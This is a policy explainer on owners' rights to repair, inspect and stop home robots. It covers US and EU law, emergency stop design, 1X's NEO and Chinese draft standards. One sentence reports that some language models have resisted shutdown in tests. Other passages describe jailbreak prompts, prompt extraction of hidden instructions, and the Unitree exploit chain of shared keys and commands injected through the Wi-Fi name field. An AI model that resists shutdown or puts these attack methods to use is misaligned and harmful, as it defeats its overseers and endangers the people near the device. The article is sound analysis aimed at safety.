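A manufacturer's limits can also be wrong. The kind of emissions shutdown that strands a tractor could once cut an ambulance's power, and in 2012 the EPA changed its rules to let makers of emergency vehicles prevent this. That is a reasonable way to relax a limit, because somebody had to justify the change and it then applied to every such vehicle. Letting each ambulance driver reprogram the engine would have been quicker but much harder to check.

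Owners of machines that can hurt bystanders should be able to read everything and reset the machine while standing beside it, but relaxing a safety limit should need approval from someone else. The Deere order comes fairly close to this. It lets farmers read fault codes and restart their machines, and it keeps calibration within factory settings, although it also allows wireless software updates. The Massachusetts law would also come close if carmakers followed NHTSA's short-range compromise.

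Neither gives owners a right to make a safety limit stricter. A farmer with small children might want a driverless tractor to stop much further from people than the factory setting requires, or a family might want a home robot to move at half speed. Such changes seldom endanger anyone else, so the case for blocking them is weak. A vendor could offer them in a settings menu without giving owners access to its code.

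## The US ban on breaking digital locks and the refused exemption for AI research

The Deere order entitles farmers to the company's own repair software. Owners whose vendor offers no such software may have to get past a machine's software locks themselves, which in the United States can violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 to protect films, music and other works from digital piracy. Copyright also covers software, so the law protects the lock on a robot's firmware much as it protects the lock on a DVD.

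### What section 1201 forbids

An owner breaks the ban on bypassing digital locks if three things are true:

1. The lock protects a copyrighted work, such as the robot's firmware.
2. The lock controls access to that work, so that people normally need a password, a key or some other process the copyright owner has approved.
3. The owner decrypts, disables or otherwise gets round the lock without the copyright owner's permission. The vendor usually holds the copyright, and selling somebody a robot does not normally give them permission to open its software.

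Breaking a digital lock is a separate offence from copying. *Unbalanced Interests*, from the Engelberg Center at New York University, gives the example of a bootlegger who copies a film from a DVD and is liable twice, once for the copies and once for breaking the lock. A robot's owner who breaks a lock can be liable even without copying anything unlawfully. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act, and wilfully breaking the ban for profit is a crime.

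Courts disagree about how far the ban reaches into household devices. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the maker of a garage door opener sued a company that sold a universal remote for it. The appeals court rejected the claim because customers were entitled to open their own garage doors, and doing so infringed nobody's copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a different appeals court declined to follow that reasoning and held that breaking a lock can be illegal even if it has nothing to do with infringement, so an owner's risk depends partly on where they live.

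The ban also applies only if the lock actually controls access to the software. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the court found that a printer maker's check on replacement cartridges did not count as a lock on the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software from its memory. Similarly, Harishankar Narayanan probably broke no digital lock, because the debugging port on his vacuum required no password. As vendors close such gaps, the same inspection will more often require breaking a lock.

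### A right to open the device, but no tool to buy

Section 1201 separately forbids anyone to make, import, sell or otherwise supply tools for breaking digital locks. The ban covers a product or service if its main purpose is to break locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking them.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt people from the ban on breaking digital locks. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes in a footnote that the statute gives no authority to grant exemptions from the separate ban on supplying tools to break them.

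Suppose a vendor has encrypted its robot's firmware, and an owner needs to read it to learn why an arm keeps stopping. An exemption may let the owner decrypt it. But a company that sells a program for decrypting that firmware risks a lawsuit, even if all its customers have the right to use the program. A repair shop that charges to unlock robots may also be breaking the law, because the ban covers services. Read literally, the ban even covers an owner who writes a program for their own use, though that reading would make exemptions nearly worthless.

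In practice the exemptions mostly help people who can break the locks themselves. AI coding assistants may enlarge that group, since an owner could ask one to write a program that does this. It is unclear whether the AI company would then have supplied a forbidden tool.

State repair laws in Oregon and Colorado can require a vendor to supply its repair software. Device owners then use it with the copyright holder's permission, so they don't have to break a digital lock. For most people, this is more useful than an exemption, as long as the vendor still exists.

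One of the statute's permanent exemptions lets people break a lock to make an independently written program work with the locked one, and also lets them share the tools for doing so. The developers who revived the Humane AI Pin could try to rely on this exemption. But the court in *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* rejected this defence for the volunteers' Blizzard server, partly because people could play pirated copies of games on it.

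Another permanent exemption lets people disable the hidden collection of personal information about their online activities. It does not apply if the vendor clearly notified them of the collection, and the floor plans a robot vacuum makes are difficult to count as online activities.

### The exemptions for repair and security research

The Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) sets out the current temporary exemptions, which last until October 2027. To get one, supporters must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a type of work over the next three years.

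The exemption for repairing consumer devices would cover most home robots. It has these conditions:

- The person must have acquired the device lawfully, and its maker must have designed it mainly for consumers.
- Breaking the lock must be a necessary step in diagnosing, maintaining or repairing the device.
- The purpose must not be to reach other copyrighted works, such as films stored on it.

Under the exemption, repair means making the device work to its original specifications or to authorised changes in them. Like Washington's repair law, the exemption therefore probably does not help an owner who wants to turn off a robot's face recognition. The exemption for cars and tractors also allows lawful modification, so owners oddly have more freedom to alter the software of a two-tonne car than that of a vacuum.

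A separate exemption lets owners of voice assistants add or remove software, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. This exemption comes closest to a right to disable an AI feature, but it would not cover a robot vacuum.

Under the security research exemption, people may break a lock on a device they have lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has agreed. They must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in good faith, in conditions designed to avoid harming anyone, and must use what they learn mainly to make such devices safer or more secure. The exemption does not protect them from other laws, such as those against hacking. It suits someone like tokay0, who worked on his own Shark vacuum, but it would not let a researcher break into a vendor's servers without permission.

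No current exemption specifically covers devices whose vendor has closed, except one for video games that have lost their servers. The owner of an abandoned companion robot could reasonably argue that connecting it to a new server is a repair because it restores the robot's original function, but that argument is untested.

Exemptions can also lapse through neglect. In the 2024 round, nobody asked to renew one that had let people with physical disabilities use alternative controls for video games, so the Copyright Office did not consider it for renewal.

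### The medical device ruling and the 2027 round

Makers of medical devices have fought the repair exemption for their machines in court. On 1 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against two industry groups in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*, the court held that using copyrighted programs and data to repair the devices is fair use, which copyright law permits without the copyright holder's consent. The ruling does not directly concern home robots, but its reasoning should help their owners too, because someone repairing a robot also uses its software to get the machine working rather than to sell copies.

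Eight weeks later, the Copyright Office put the same exemption back in doubt. Its notice of 28 October, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), proposes to renew every existing exemption except the one for medical devices, which now has to go through the full process for new requests. The Office has not rejected the exemption, which remains in force until October 2027.

Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, a newsletter for investors, explains that the change followed sworn statements from device executives, submitted by the trade group AdvaMed. AdvaMed argued that manufacturers sell servicing software and manuals separately from the software that runs the machine, and protect them with different locks. On that view, a repairer who breaks the locks on servicing materials is taking a product the manufacturer sells.

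A robot vendor could say the same of its diagnostic program. The argument has some force, because fair use depends partly on whether the use harms the market for the work. It is much weaker if the vendor refuses to sell the program to owners.

The exemptions the Office intends to renew include those for repairing consumer devices and for security research. Renewal is fairly easy if nobody objects, as Weinberg found when he asked to keep the exemption for using other companies' materials in 3D printers (*Keep 3D Printers Unlocked*, 2026).

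The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested medical one, into ten classes. Gayed names six:

- captioning
- disc playback
- removing automatic content recognition from smart televisions
- two classes on video games
- a broad class on repair, which includes medical devices

None of these six classes is specifically for AI research or abandoned devices, though the repair class might help some owners whose vendor has closed. The television class would help people who want to disable a feature such as automatic content recognition, which identifies what is on the screen and can let vendors track what a household watches. The current exemption lets owners add software to a smart television but does not mention removing it.

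Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Replies are due on 22 March, and any new exemptions should start in October.

Gayed reports that, in the notice, the Office took the view that researchers at nonprofit institutions may break locks to compile AI training data under an exemption for analysing large collections of texts and films. However, no exemption specifically permits researchers to break locks to examine the model in a robot.

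### The request to exempt AI research

In the ninth round of exemptions, which ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to bypass locks on generative AI models, which produce text, images and other content, to study their biases. The Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and OpenPolicy backed him and asked for the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research on all kinds of AI system, including tests for discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful output. A group of academics joined them. One study they cited tested whether chatbots could be made to break OpenAI's rules in 13 areas, such as fraud, malware and physical harm.

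App developers, entertainment companies and the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the request. They called it far too broad and said its supporters had not identified a lock that blocked the research.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, thought the research valuable and probably lawful, but recommended refusing the exemption. Her main reason, given in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), was that the companies running the models were obstructing the research through their control of the service. They can close a researcher's account, limit the number of questions or change the model during a test, and an exemption from copyright law would not stop them.

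She also thought that the researchers were probably not breaking locks at all:

- **Accounts.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may breach the terms of service, but still logs in with a valid password. Most of the trial courts that have considered similar conduct have held that this does not bypass a lock. Hacking the login system would be different.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often someone can send questions. A program that waits longer between questions is obeying the limit.
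- **Safeguards.** A company may filter questions and answers, add hidden instructions to each question, or train the model to avoid harmful replies. None of these requires a key, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets through. A "jailbreak" prompt, which might disguise a forbidden question as role play, goes through the same process as any other.

The supporters had no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. One man who was testing whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures lost his accounts, but he opened two more and finished the project. Perlmutter also worried that granting an unnecessary exemption would imply that similar research was illegal without one.

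The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed with the refusal. It accepted the Register of Copyrights' view of accounts and rate limits, but argued that using a prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as breaking a digital lock. NTIA (2024) also complained that companies misuse digital locks for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as resisting research into product flaws.

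Perlmutter had the better argument on the evidence before her. But courts don't have to follow her view that section 1201 probably doesn't apply, so a cautious university lawyer may still advise against a project. The refusal also did nothing to protect researchers from losing their accounts.

### A model stored inside a device

The Hacking Policy Council's proposed wording would have covered a lawfully bought home robot. But the supporters offered no examples of research on such devices, so Perlmutter considered only models that companies run as online services. She did not decide how to treat a model inside the machine, and some of her reasons for refusing apply to that case better than others.

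Her main reason hardly applies to a robot whose model runs on a chip in the owner's home, because the vendor cannot cut off access to the model by closing an account, although a software tether might let it disable the whole robot. The U.S. Copyright Office quotes a paper which found that independent researchers concentrate on Meta's open models because they can download and test them without risking account suspension. If the robot's model runs on the vendor's servers, however, her reasoning applies in full. The owner could then lose the use of the robot, a greater loss than the subscription fees that Midjourney's critic lost.

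Her second reason applies to tests such as talking to a robot or holding objects in front of its camera, which do not involve breaking a lock. It does not apply to copying an encrypted model off the chip, because the statute expressly lists decryption as a way of bypassing a lock. Section 1201 may therefore obstruct research on devices more than research on chatbots.

The vendor's claim might be weak because section 1201 covers only locks on copyrighted works, and Perlmutter noted that nobody has conclusively settled whether copyright protects AI models. But the same lock will often also protect the firmware, which copyright does cover.

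A future request would need the evidence this one lacked, such as a particular robot, the lock on it, and a project that somebody abandoned for fear of section 1201. It would avoid one of Perlmutter's concerns, that researchers would use other companies' servers at those companies' expense. It would also have to answer the objection that televisions and disc players now contain AI, perhaps by covering only home robots. Petitions for the current round closed on 24 August 2026, so a new request would normally have to wait for the exemptions that start in October 2030.

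Until then, researchers have to fit their work into the existing exemptions. If a printed pattern can stop a robot's camera from detecting a person, an attacker could exploit that vulnerability, so the security exemption should cover the research. If the robot simply fails to recognise small children, no attacker is involved, and the failure may not count as a "security flaw" even though it could be more dangerous. NTIA asked Perlmutter to interpret the exemption to include some trustworthiness research, but she declined. The repair exemption might help if the robot doesn't work as its specifications say it should.

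Permission to alter the model would be harder to justify than permission to inspect it. A study the academics cited found that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to.

### What an inspection of AI needs

If a home robot bumps into a toddler, an owner with every legal right to find out why still needs something to examine.

The firmware contains the ordinary program around the AI model. A specialist could use it to learn how fast the robot may move near people, how certain the model must be before the robot stops, and whether a remote operator can override it. That might solve the case if, for example, the program ignores the camera when the robot reverses. But the firmware is in machine code, without the programmers' notes, so reading it takes skill and time. It also doesn't show whether the model can recognise a toddler.

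A good log of the incident might record that the camera was working, that the model labelled the child a cushion, and that the robot therefore never received an order to stop, which would point to the model as the cause. However, the vendor chooses what the robot records and how long it keeps the entries. Narayanan's log recorded a command but not why iLife's system had sent it.

The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how strongly each part of the model influences the next. Even a small vision model can have millions of them, all unlabelled. The model recognises a toddler through the combined effect of many weights, which also help it recognise other things. The weights don't include a list of training pictures, so the owner cannot look up whether the model was trained on pictures of children lying on the floor.

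Researchers have found some meaningful patterns in the activity of running models. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model keep mentioning the bridge. Such work still explains only part of what a model does.

A copy of the weights is useful mainly because it lets a researcher run the model, provided they also have the model's design and the software that prepares its input. They could test the model on thousands of pictures of toddlers in different positions and lighting, look for what the failures have in common, and repeat the test after an update.

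Test access lets the owner run the system repeatedly and record the results. For example, the owner could roll a doll into the robot's path and count how often the robot stops. The test measures how often the robot fails in those conditions, but not why, and it takes many trials. A robot that fails in 1 per cent of trials has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 passes in a row, the owner could be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

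The system also has to stay the same during the test. The academics who supported the 2024 request complained that companies change models without documenting it, withdraw technical data about their outputs, and do not disclose which model a product uses. The owner of a robot that runs its model locally can avoid some of these problems by disconnecting it from updates.

Testing a robot from outside can reveal much about its behaviour without breaking any digital lock, although the licence terms may restrict such testing. Section 1201 mainly makes it harder to search the firmware and the model for the causes of that behaviour.

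### What EU law allows

The EU's Software Directive of 2009 gives lawful users of a program the right to observe, study and test how it works while running it normally. Licence terms cannot remove this right, and users do not have to apply for it every three years. It would cover the doll test, but only for the robot's software.

The rules are stricter for decompiling, which means turning machine code back into a form that people can read. Under Article 6 of the directive, a lawful user may decompile a program without permission in order to make an independently written program work with it. They may decompile only the parts they need, must not already have ready access to the information needed to make the programs work together, and may not use that information for other purposes. Someone writing a replacement server for an abandoned robot could qualify, but not someone who only wants to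 know whether the robot is safe.

The Court of Justice of the EU gave owners a second ground for decompiling software in *Top System v Belgian State* (2021). Selor, the office that recruited Belgium's civil servants, used software from a company called Top System and had decompiled part of it to disable a faulty function. The court held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, including by disabling a function. The buyer does not have to meet the conditions that apply to decompiling for interoperability, but may decompile only as far as the correction requires and may not use the results for anything else.

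A contract can regulate how the buyer corrects errors, for instance by requiring the vendor to do the work, but it cannot prohibit correction altogether. The ruling is more useful to a robot's owner than the American repair exemption in one way, because it expressly accepts disabling a function as a correction. An owner might use it to turn off an obstacle detector that keeps stopping the robot for no reason, though that could make the robot more dangerous. The ruling would not help an owner who dislikes a camera that works properly, because it covers only errors, meaning defects that make the program malfunction.

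The directive also restricts tool suppliers less than US law does. It targets products intended solely to help people remove or bypass a program's protection without authorisation, so a diagnostic tool with other real uses should be legally safer to sell in the EU than in the United States. Stricter EU rules apply to locks on films and music, which could matter for a robot that plays them.

These rights fit AI models poorly. The directive covers computer programs, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as one. If it doesn't, the *Top System* ruling would not give an owner the right to extract it. The vendor might also protect the weights as a trade secret. EU trade secrets law generally lets people learn a secret by taking apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. The vendor will try to create that duty in the licence terms. An owner who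 decrypted the file would still need to run the model to learn much from it.

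## Stopping a robot in the home: emergency stops, remote control and draft rules

Owners need a way to stop a home robot that walks into a toddler, even if they never learn why it did so. Cutting the power is enough for a smart speaker or a robot vacuum, because the device stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs its motors running to stay upright, so switching it off can make it fall and hurt someone.

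### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

A two-legged robot balances by repeatedly measuring and correcting its posture. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, require the robot to update its readings of its body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. E Lei, whose organisation led drafting of the movement standard, says in the Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) that a humanoid with slower readings can barely move.

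Engineers divide stops into three categories, which come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once, and nothing controls the machine while it comes to rest.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

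Suppose a two-legged robot is carrying a pan of hot oil across a kitchen when a child runs in front of it. If a category 0 stop cuts power to its motors, its knees give way, and a pan held at worktop height reaches the floor in under half a second. The robot also falls, perhaps on the child. Brakes that clamp the joints when the power fails would stop the legs folding, but a robot that locks in mid-stride can still topple.

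In a category 1 stop, the robot would plant its foot, put down the pan, lower itself to the floor and only then lose power. This is much better for everybody in the kitchen if there is time, but it takes at least a second or two and requires working sensors, motors and balancing software. If a software fault sent the robot towards the child, the same software may also fail during the stop. A designer can guard against this with a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whatever the robot is doing. In 2025 the American company Agility Robotics added a category 1 stop to Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot.

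In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered, and the robot stands still and holds the pan until an adult takes it away. That suits a pause, but the robot could move again. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, therefore accepts only categories 0 and 1.

The right way to stop a robot also depends on what it is touching. If its hand has closed around a child's arm, a robot that stands still with its power on may keep holding the arm. A better design would release its grip while the legs keep balancing. A robot on a wide, wheeled base avoids most of this problem because it can lose all power without falling over. That is a good reason to prefer wheels in a home with small children and no stairs.

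The categories date from a time when most machines stayed upright without software. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards. Physical safety and cybersecurity overlap in a robot's stop control, because someone who hacks the robot may be able to block it.

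### Hardware stops and software requests

A hardware stop cuts power to the motors without going through the robot's main computer. Pressing the button opens a circuit, so the motors lose their driving force even if the computer has crashed or an intruder is controlling it. A controlled stop also needs some computing, so machine builders often use a small safety controller, which runs its own simple program and can cut the power if the main computer doesn't respond in time.

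A spoken "stop" or a button in a phone app works only if the robot's software receives the command and acts on it. Kitchen noise can drown out the word, the connection between phone and robot, which may run through the vendor's servers, can drop, and the software can fail to respond. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop should work even if the model does not comply.

Requests are still useful because an owner usually just wants the robot to stop a task such as loading the dishwasher, and a voice command does that without anyone having to walk up to a moving machine. A button on the robot's back is hard to reach if the robot is facing you, and a small child can't reach it at all. A handheld wireless button solves this, but it can lose its connection to the robot. If the robot stops whenever that happens, a flat battery can make it fall, but if it keeps going, the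 button may do nothing in an emergency. A category 1 stop makes the more cautious option, stopping, easier to accept because the robot sits down instead of collapsing.

Visitors and children also need to know how to stop the machine. Satyress, a Californian company developing a four-legged rescue robot called ThreeHalves, has published instructions for this on its website. According to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), the company describes brakes and pin locks that immobilise the robot if a system fails, and air reservoirs that a person can pierce to stop it moving. Some people online suspect that ThreeHalves is an art project. Makers of home robots could still publish similar instructions, which a stranger could follow without an account, although few families would want to stop their robot by puncturing it.

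### What 1X has disclosed about NEO

NEO is a two-legged home robot from 1X, a Norwegian-American company. It is 1.68 metres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and can lift 70, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription.

The NEO robot was heavily publicized before the first deliveries, and it is still hard to tell how many homes have one. In July 2026, Mielnik expected it to reach American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota*). Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors from the same summer, describes initial consumer deployments as already under way. Neither gives a number, so the evidence supports only a small early release.

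The safety features in 1X's specification are mainly meant to soften contact. NEO has a soft polymer body, covered joints that can't pinch fingers, and motors that pull on tendons and carry little momentum. The specification also lists a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash testing, where American rules allow up to 700. It gives no test conditions, so it is unclear whether the score applies to a bump from an arm or to the 30-kilogram robot falling on someone.

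The list of safety features does not include an emergency stop. NEO may well have one, since a specification leaves out details that a manual would include, but buyers should be able to find out where it is and what the robot does when someone presses it. One hint is that 1X rates the joints as 95 per cent "backdrivable", which means that a person can push them against the motors fairly easily. This would help to free a trapped hand, but it also suggests that NEO's legs would fold if the power failed, unless brakes or some other mechanism held them.

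1X's employees can also operate the robot. The company says that NEO works autonomously by default and that the owner can book a 1X "Expert" to guide it remotely through a chore it doesn't know. An October article in the Russian technology magazine Computerra, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), instead describes NEO as a $20,000 robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Particle.news' digest of press coverage, *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*, also reports that early demonstrations were slow and error-prone and relied a good deal on remote operators.

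1X has promised that these operators will need the owner's approval, will see anyone in the room only as a blurred image, and will respect no-go zones that the owner sets in the app. *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, from the independent directory Robots in Life, adds that the owner must approve each connection and can restrict the hours when operators connect. The directory is not fully reliable, since it names a different computer chip from the one in 1X's specification.

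Accounts of the no-go zones also differ. The trade site The Robot Report describes them as places where the robot will never go, while the directory Robots in Life describes them as areas closed to remote operators. The difference matters to a parent who marks the nursery as a no-go zone, because under the second description NEO could still enter on its own. In either case, software enforces the boundary, so it will work only as long as the robot can locate itself correctly.

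Someone who approves a remote session also needs the power to end it. If an operator misjudges the distance to a child, the parent has no time to open an app and withdraw consent. The parent's stop command should override the operator's controls immediately, and the operator should not be able to restart the robot. 1X's product page does not describe what happens when the parent's and operator's commands conflict.

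NEO can't yet do everything offline. Its language model is built in, and Robots in Life reports that its own computer handles basic behaviour, but remote help needs the internet and there is no fully autonomous local mode. The specification lists 5G as well as Wi-Fi, so switching off the home router may leave a connection open, as with the Hookii lawnmower. Owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone and a headset, so somebody who steals an owner's login might be able to do the same.

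### The Unitree flaws

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed how an intruder could take over robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaws affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

Owners used Bluetooth to connect a new robot to their Wi-Fi. Unitree had encrypted this connection with the same keys in every robot, and the keys had become public. An intruder could pass the robot's login check just by encrypting the word "unitree". The intruder could then hide a command in the field for the Wi-Fi network's name or password, and the robot would run it with the highest level of access.

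The researchers' demonstration only restarted the robot, but an intruder with that access could install spyware, block updates or, in principle, interfere with the robot's movements. An infected robot could also find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Bluetooth normally reaches only tens of metres, so the first attack needed someone nearby, unlike the attack on the Shark vacuums. But one infected robot in a block of flats or a warehouse might have infected others nearby.

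Access of this kind can undermine a stop that relies on software. For example, Unitree's handheld controller has a damping command that makes the joints resist movement, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. The robot's own computers carry out this command, so an intruder who controlled them might be able to make the robot ignore it. The intruder could not block a switch that physically disconnects the battery.

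Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025. They said the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, after the flaws had become public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, the researchers advised owners to put the robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Makris said owners would have to hack the robot to secure it properly. This puts them in a similar position to the people who revived the Humane AI Pin.

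In July 2026 the Trump administration responded by announcing restrictions on new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots, partly out of concern that foreign adversaries could interfere with them remotely. The restrictions don't help households that already have a G1, or require robots built elsewhere to have a stop that still works after the robot has been hacked.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

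The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires a machine to have at least one emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. The stop must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks", and must trigger protective movements where necessary. For a robot holding a pan, this suggests a controlled descent rather than an instant loss of power. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The stop must also work in every operating mode, so it would still have to work when a remote operator has control.

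The 2006 directive already had very similar rules on emergency stops, but the regulation adds requirements better suited to connected robots. The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks that could create a hazard, and losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour evolves as it learns may not act outside the task and space its maker defined. If such a learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot can stop, an outside body must assess it.

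Under the emergency stop rule, a maker may leave out the device if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The maker of a home humanoid could also argue against fitting one because any sudden stop makes a two-legged robot fall. That argument is reasonable against cutting the power at once, but weak against a stop that first lowers the robot to the floor.

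The other, larger loophole is that the regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The European Commission's guide to the old directive associates such appliances with housekeeping jobs like washing, cleaning and cooking, which are much like the jobs 1X wants NEO to do. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed looks more like machinery, and the EU has recognised a standard for personal care robots under the machinery rules. A humanoid that does both is hard to classify. If it counts as an appliance, the rules on radio equipment still require it to be safe, but they don't specifically require an emergency stop. The Commission could settle this with a sentence of guidance, and it would be sensible to do so before many such robots reach European homes.

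A private owner who adds a stop button to their robot for their own use does not become its manufacturer under the regulation, even if the change counts as a substantial modification, so they avoid the manufacturer's paperwork. But a badly wired button on a two-legged robot could be more dangerous than having no button.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest European law comes to requiring an off switch for AI. It requires vendors to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. To be in a safe state, a walking robot would presumably have to be sitting or lying on the floor as well as motionless.

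The article is written for organisations that use AI at work. The Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A care home with a lifting robot would be a deployer and would have to assign oversight to staff with suitable training and authority. A family with the same robot would reasonably have no such duties, but it would also have no right to a trained overseer.

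The family could still benefit from the vendor's duty to build the stop into a high-risk system, which applies whoever buys it. But many home robots will not be high-risk. AI in a product normally counts as high-risk only if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product, and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

The EU has also postponed Article 14, which was due to apply to some systems from August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Under the May 2026 political agreement that set those dates, machinery is also to get its AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the Act. Article 14 may therefore never apply directly to a home robot that counts as machinery. The emergency stop rule in the Machinery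 Regulation is more likely to help a private owner.

### China's nine planned standards

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed writing nine mandatory national standards on humanoid robots. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December. The detailed requirements are still to come. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) reports an 18-month development cycle for each standard, which would end in mid-2028.

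The ethics standard has attracted the most attention because it would require a one-touch control that turns off a robot's emotional mode. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua report, lists related rules. While switched on, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and it would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It could not lead users into emotional dependence. When an owner scraps the robot, its data would have to be destroyed beyond recovery.

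The control would let someone turn off one AI function and keep the rest. The off settings for phone assistants do not offer this choice consistently. A parent whose child's robot pleads with the child not to leave could use the control to end the pleading without taking the robot away. However, the robot would still walk and carry things with its emotional mode off, so the control would not address physical dangers such as the robot carrying a hot pan.

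*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects of the other eight standards. Two cover electrical and mechanical safety. The rest cover chargers, electromagnetic interference, encryption, the protection of sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of the machine as a whole. None is specifically about a physical stop. A requirement for one would fit best in the standards on electrical and mechanical safety, but the ministry has not yet settled what those will require, so it is too early to say whether China will mandate an emergency stop.

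An earlier Chinese report on the ethics of AI in physical machines, published in October, treats switching off mainly as a matter of choice. According to *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (Chen, 2026), Zhang Shizong of the China Electronics Standardization Institute described the report's three layers of protection: limits on what the machine can do protect people's bodies, controls on data collection protect their privacy, and clear labelling and ways to switch off protect their freedom to choose. Limits are a sound first defence because they work even if nobody reacts in time. The standards that take effect in April, for example, recommend that humanoids move no faster than 0.5 metres a second near people. A robot that brakes evenly over one second would travel 25 centimetres from that speed, compared with 70 centimetres from NEO's walking speed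 of 1.4 metres a second. But limits can fail, and a person under a fallen robot also needs the off switch for physical safety.

The ethics standard would also give each robot a tamper-proof identifier, so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. A platform that opened in Beijing in June can already assign each humanoid an identity that lasts from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the ministry proposed common rules for such identifiers as part of a plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028.

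An identifier could help someone buying a second-hand robot check whether its maker has recalled it. It could also make it easier to disable a particular robot remotely. Nothing announced so far gives the state or the vendor that power, but it would be worth settling who may use the identifier, and for what, before every robot has one. Unitree, UBTech and Agibot are among the companies helping to draft the standards. They know a lot about how these robots fail, but they also have an interest in keeping the requirements cheap to meet.

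### Who can stop the robot

| | Owner or person nearby | Vendor | Remote operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, as 1X describes it | Approves remote sessions and sets no-go zones. The listed safety features include no emergency stop. | Updates the robot and supplies the operators | Steers the robot during a session | No specific role |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Can press an emergency stop, if the regulation covers the robot | Must fit the stop and protect the controls from attack | Cannot suspend the emergency stop | Can order unsafe products off the market |
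| Article 14 of the AI Act | A professional user's staff can stop a high-risk system. Private owners have no role. | Must design the stop | Could be the person a professional user assigns | Enforces the vendor's duties |
| China's planned ethics standard | Can turn off the emotional mode | Must build in the control | No specific role | Can trace a robot by its identifier |

Only the Machinery Regulation clearly requires a physical stop within reach of anyone standing beside the machine, and it may not cover the robots people buy for housework. Under the other schemes, the person nearby either relies on a vendor's design choice or an employer for a way to stop the robot, or can control how it behaves toward people but not its motors.

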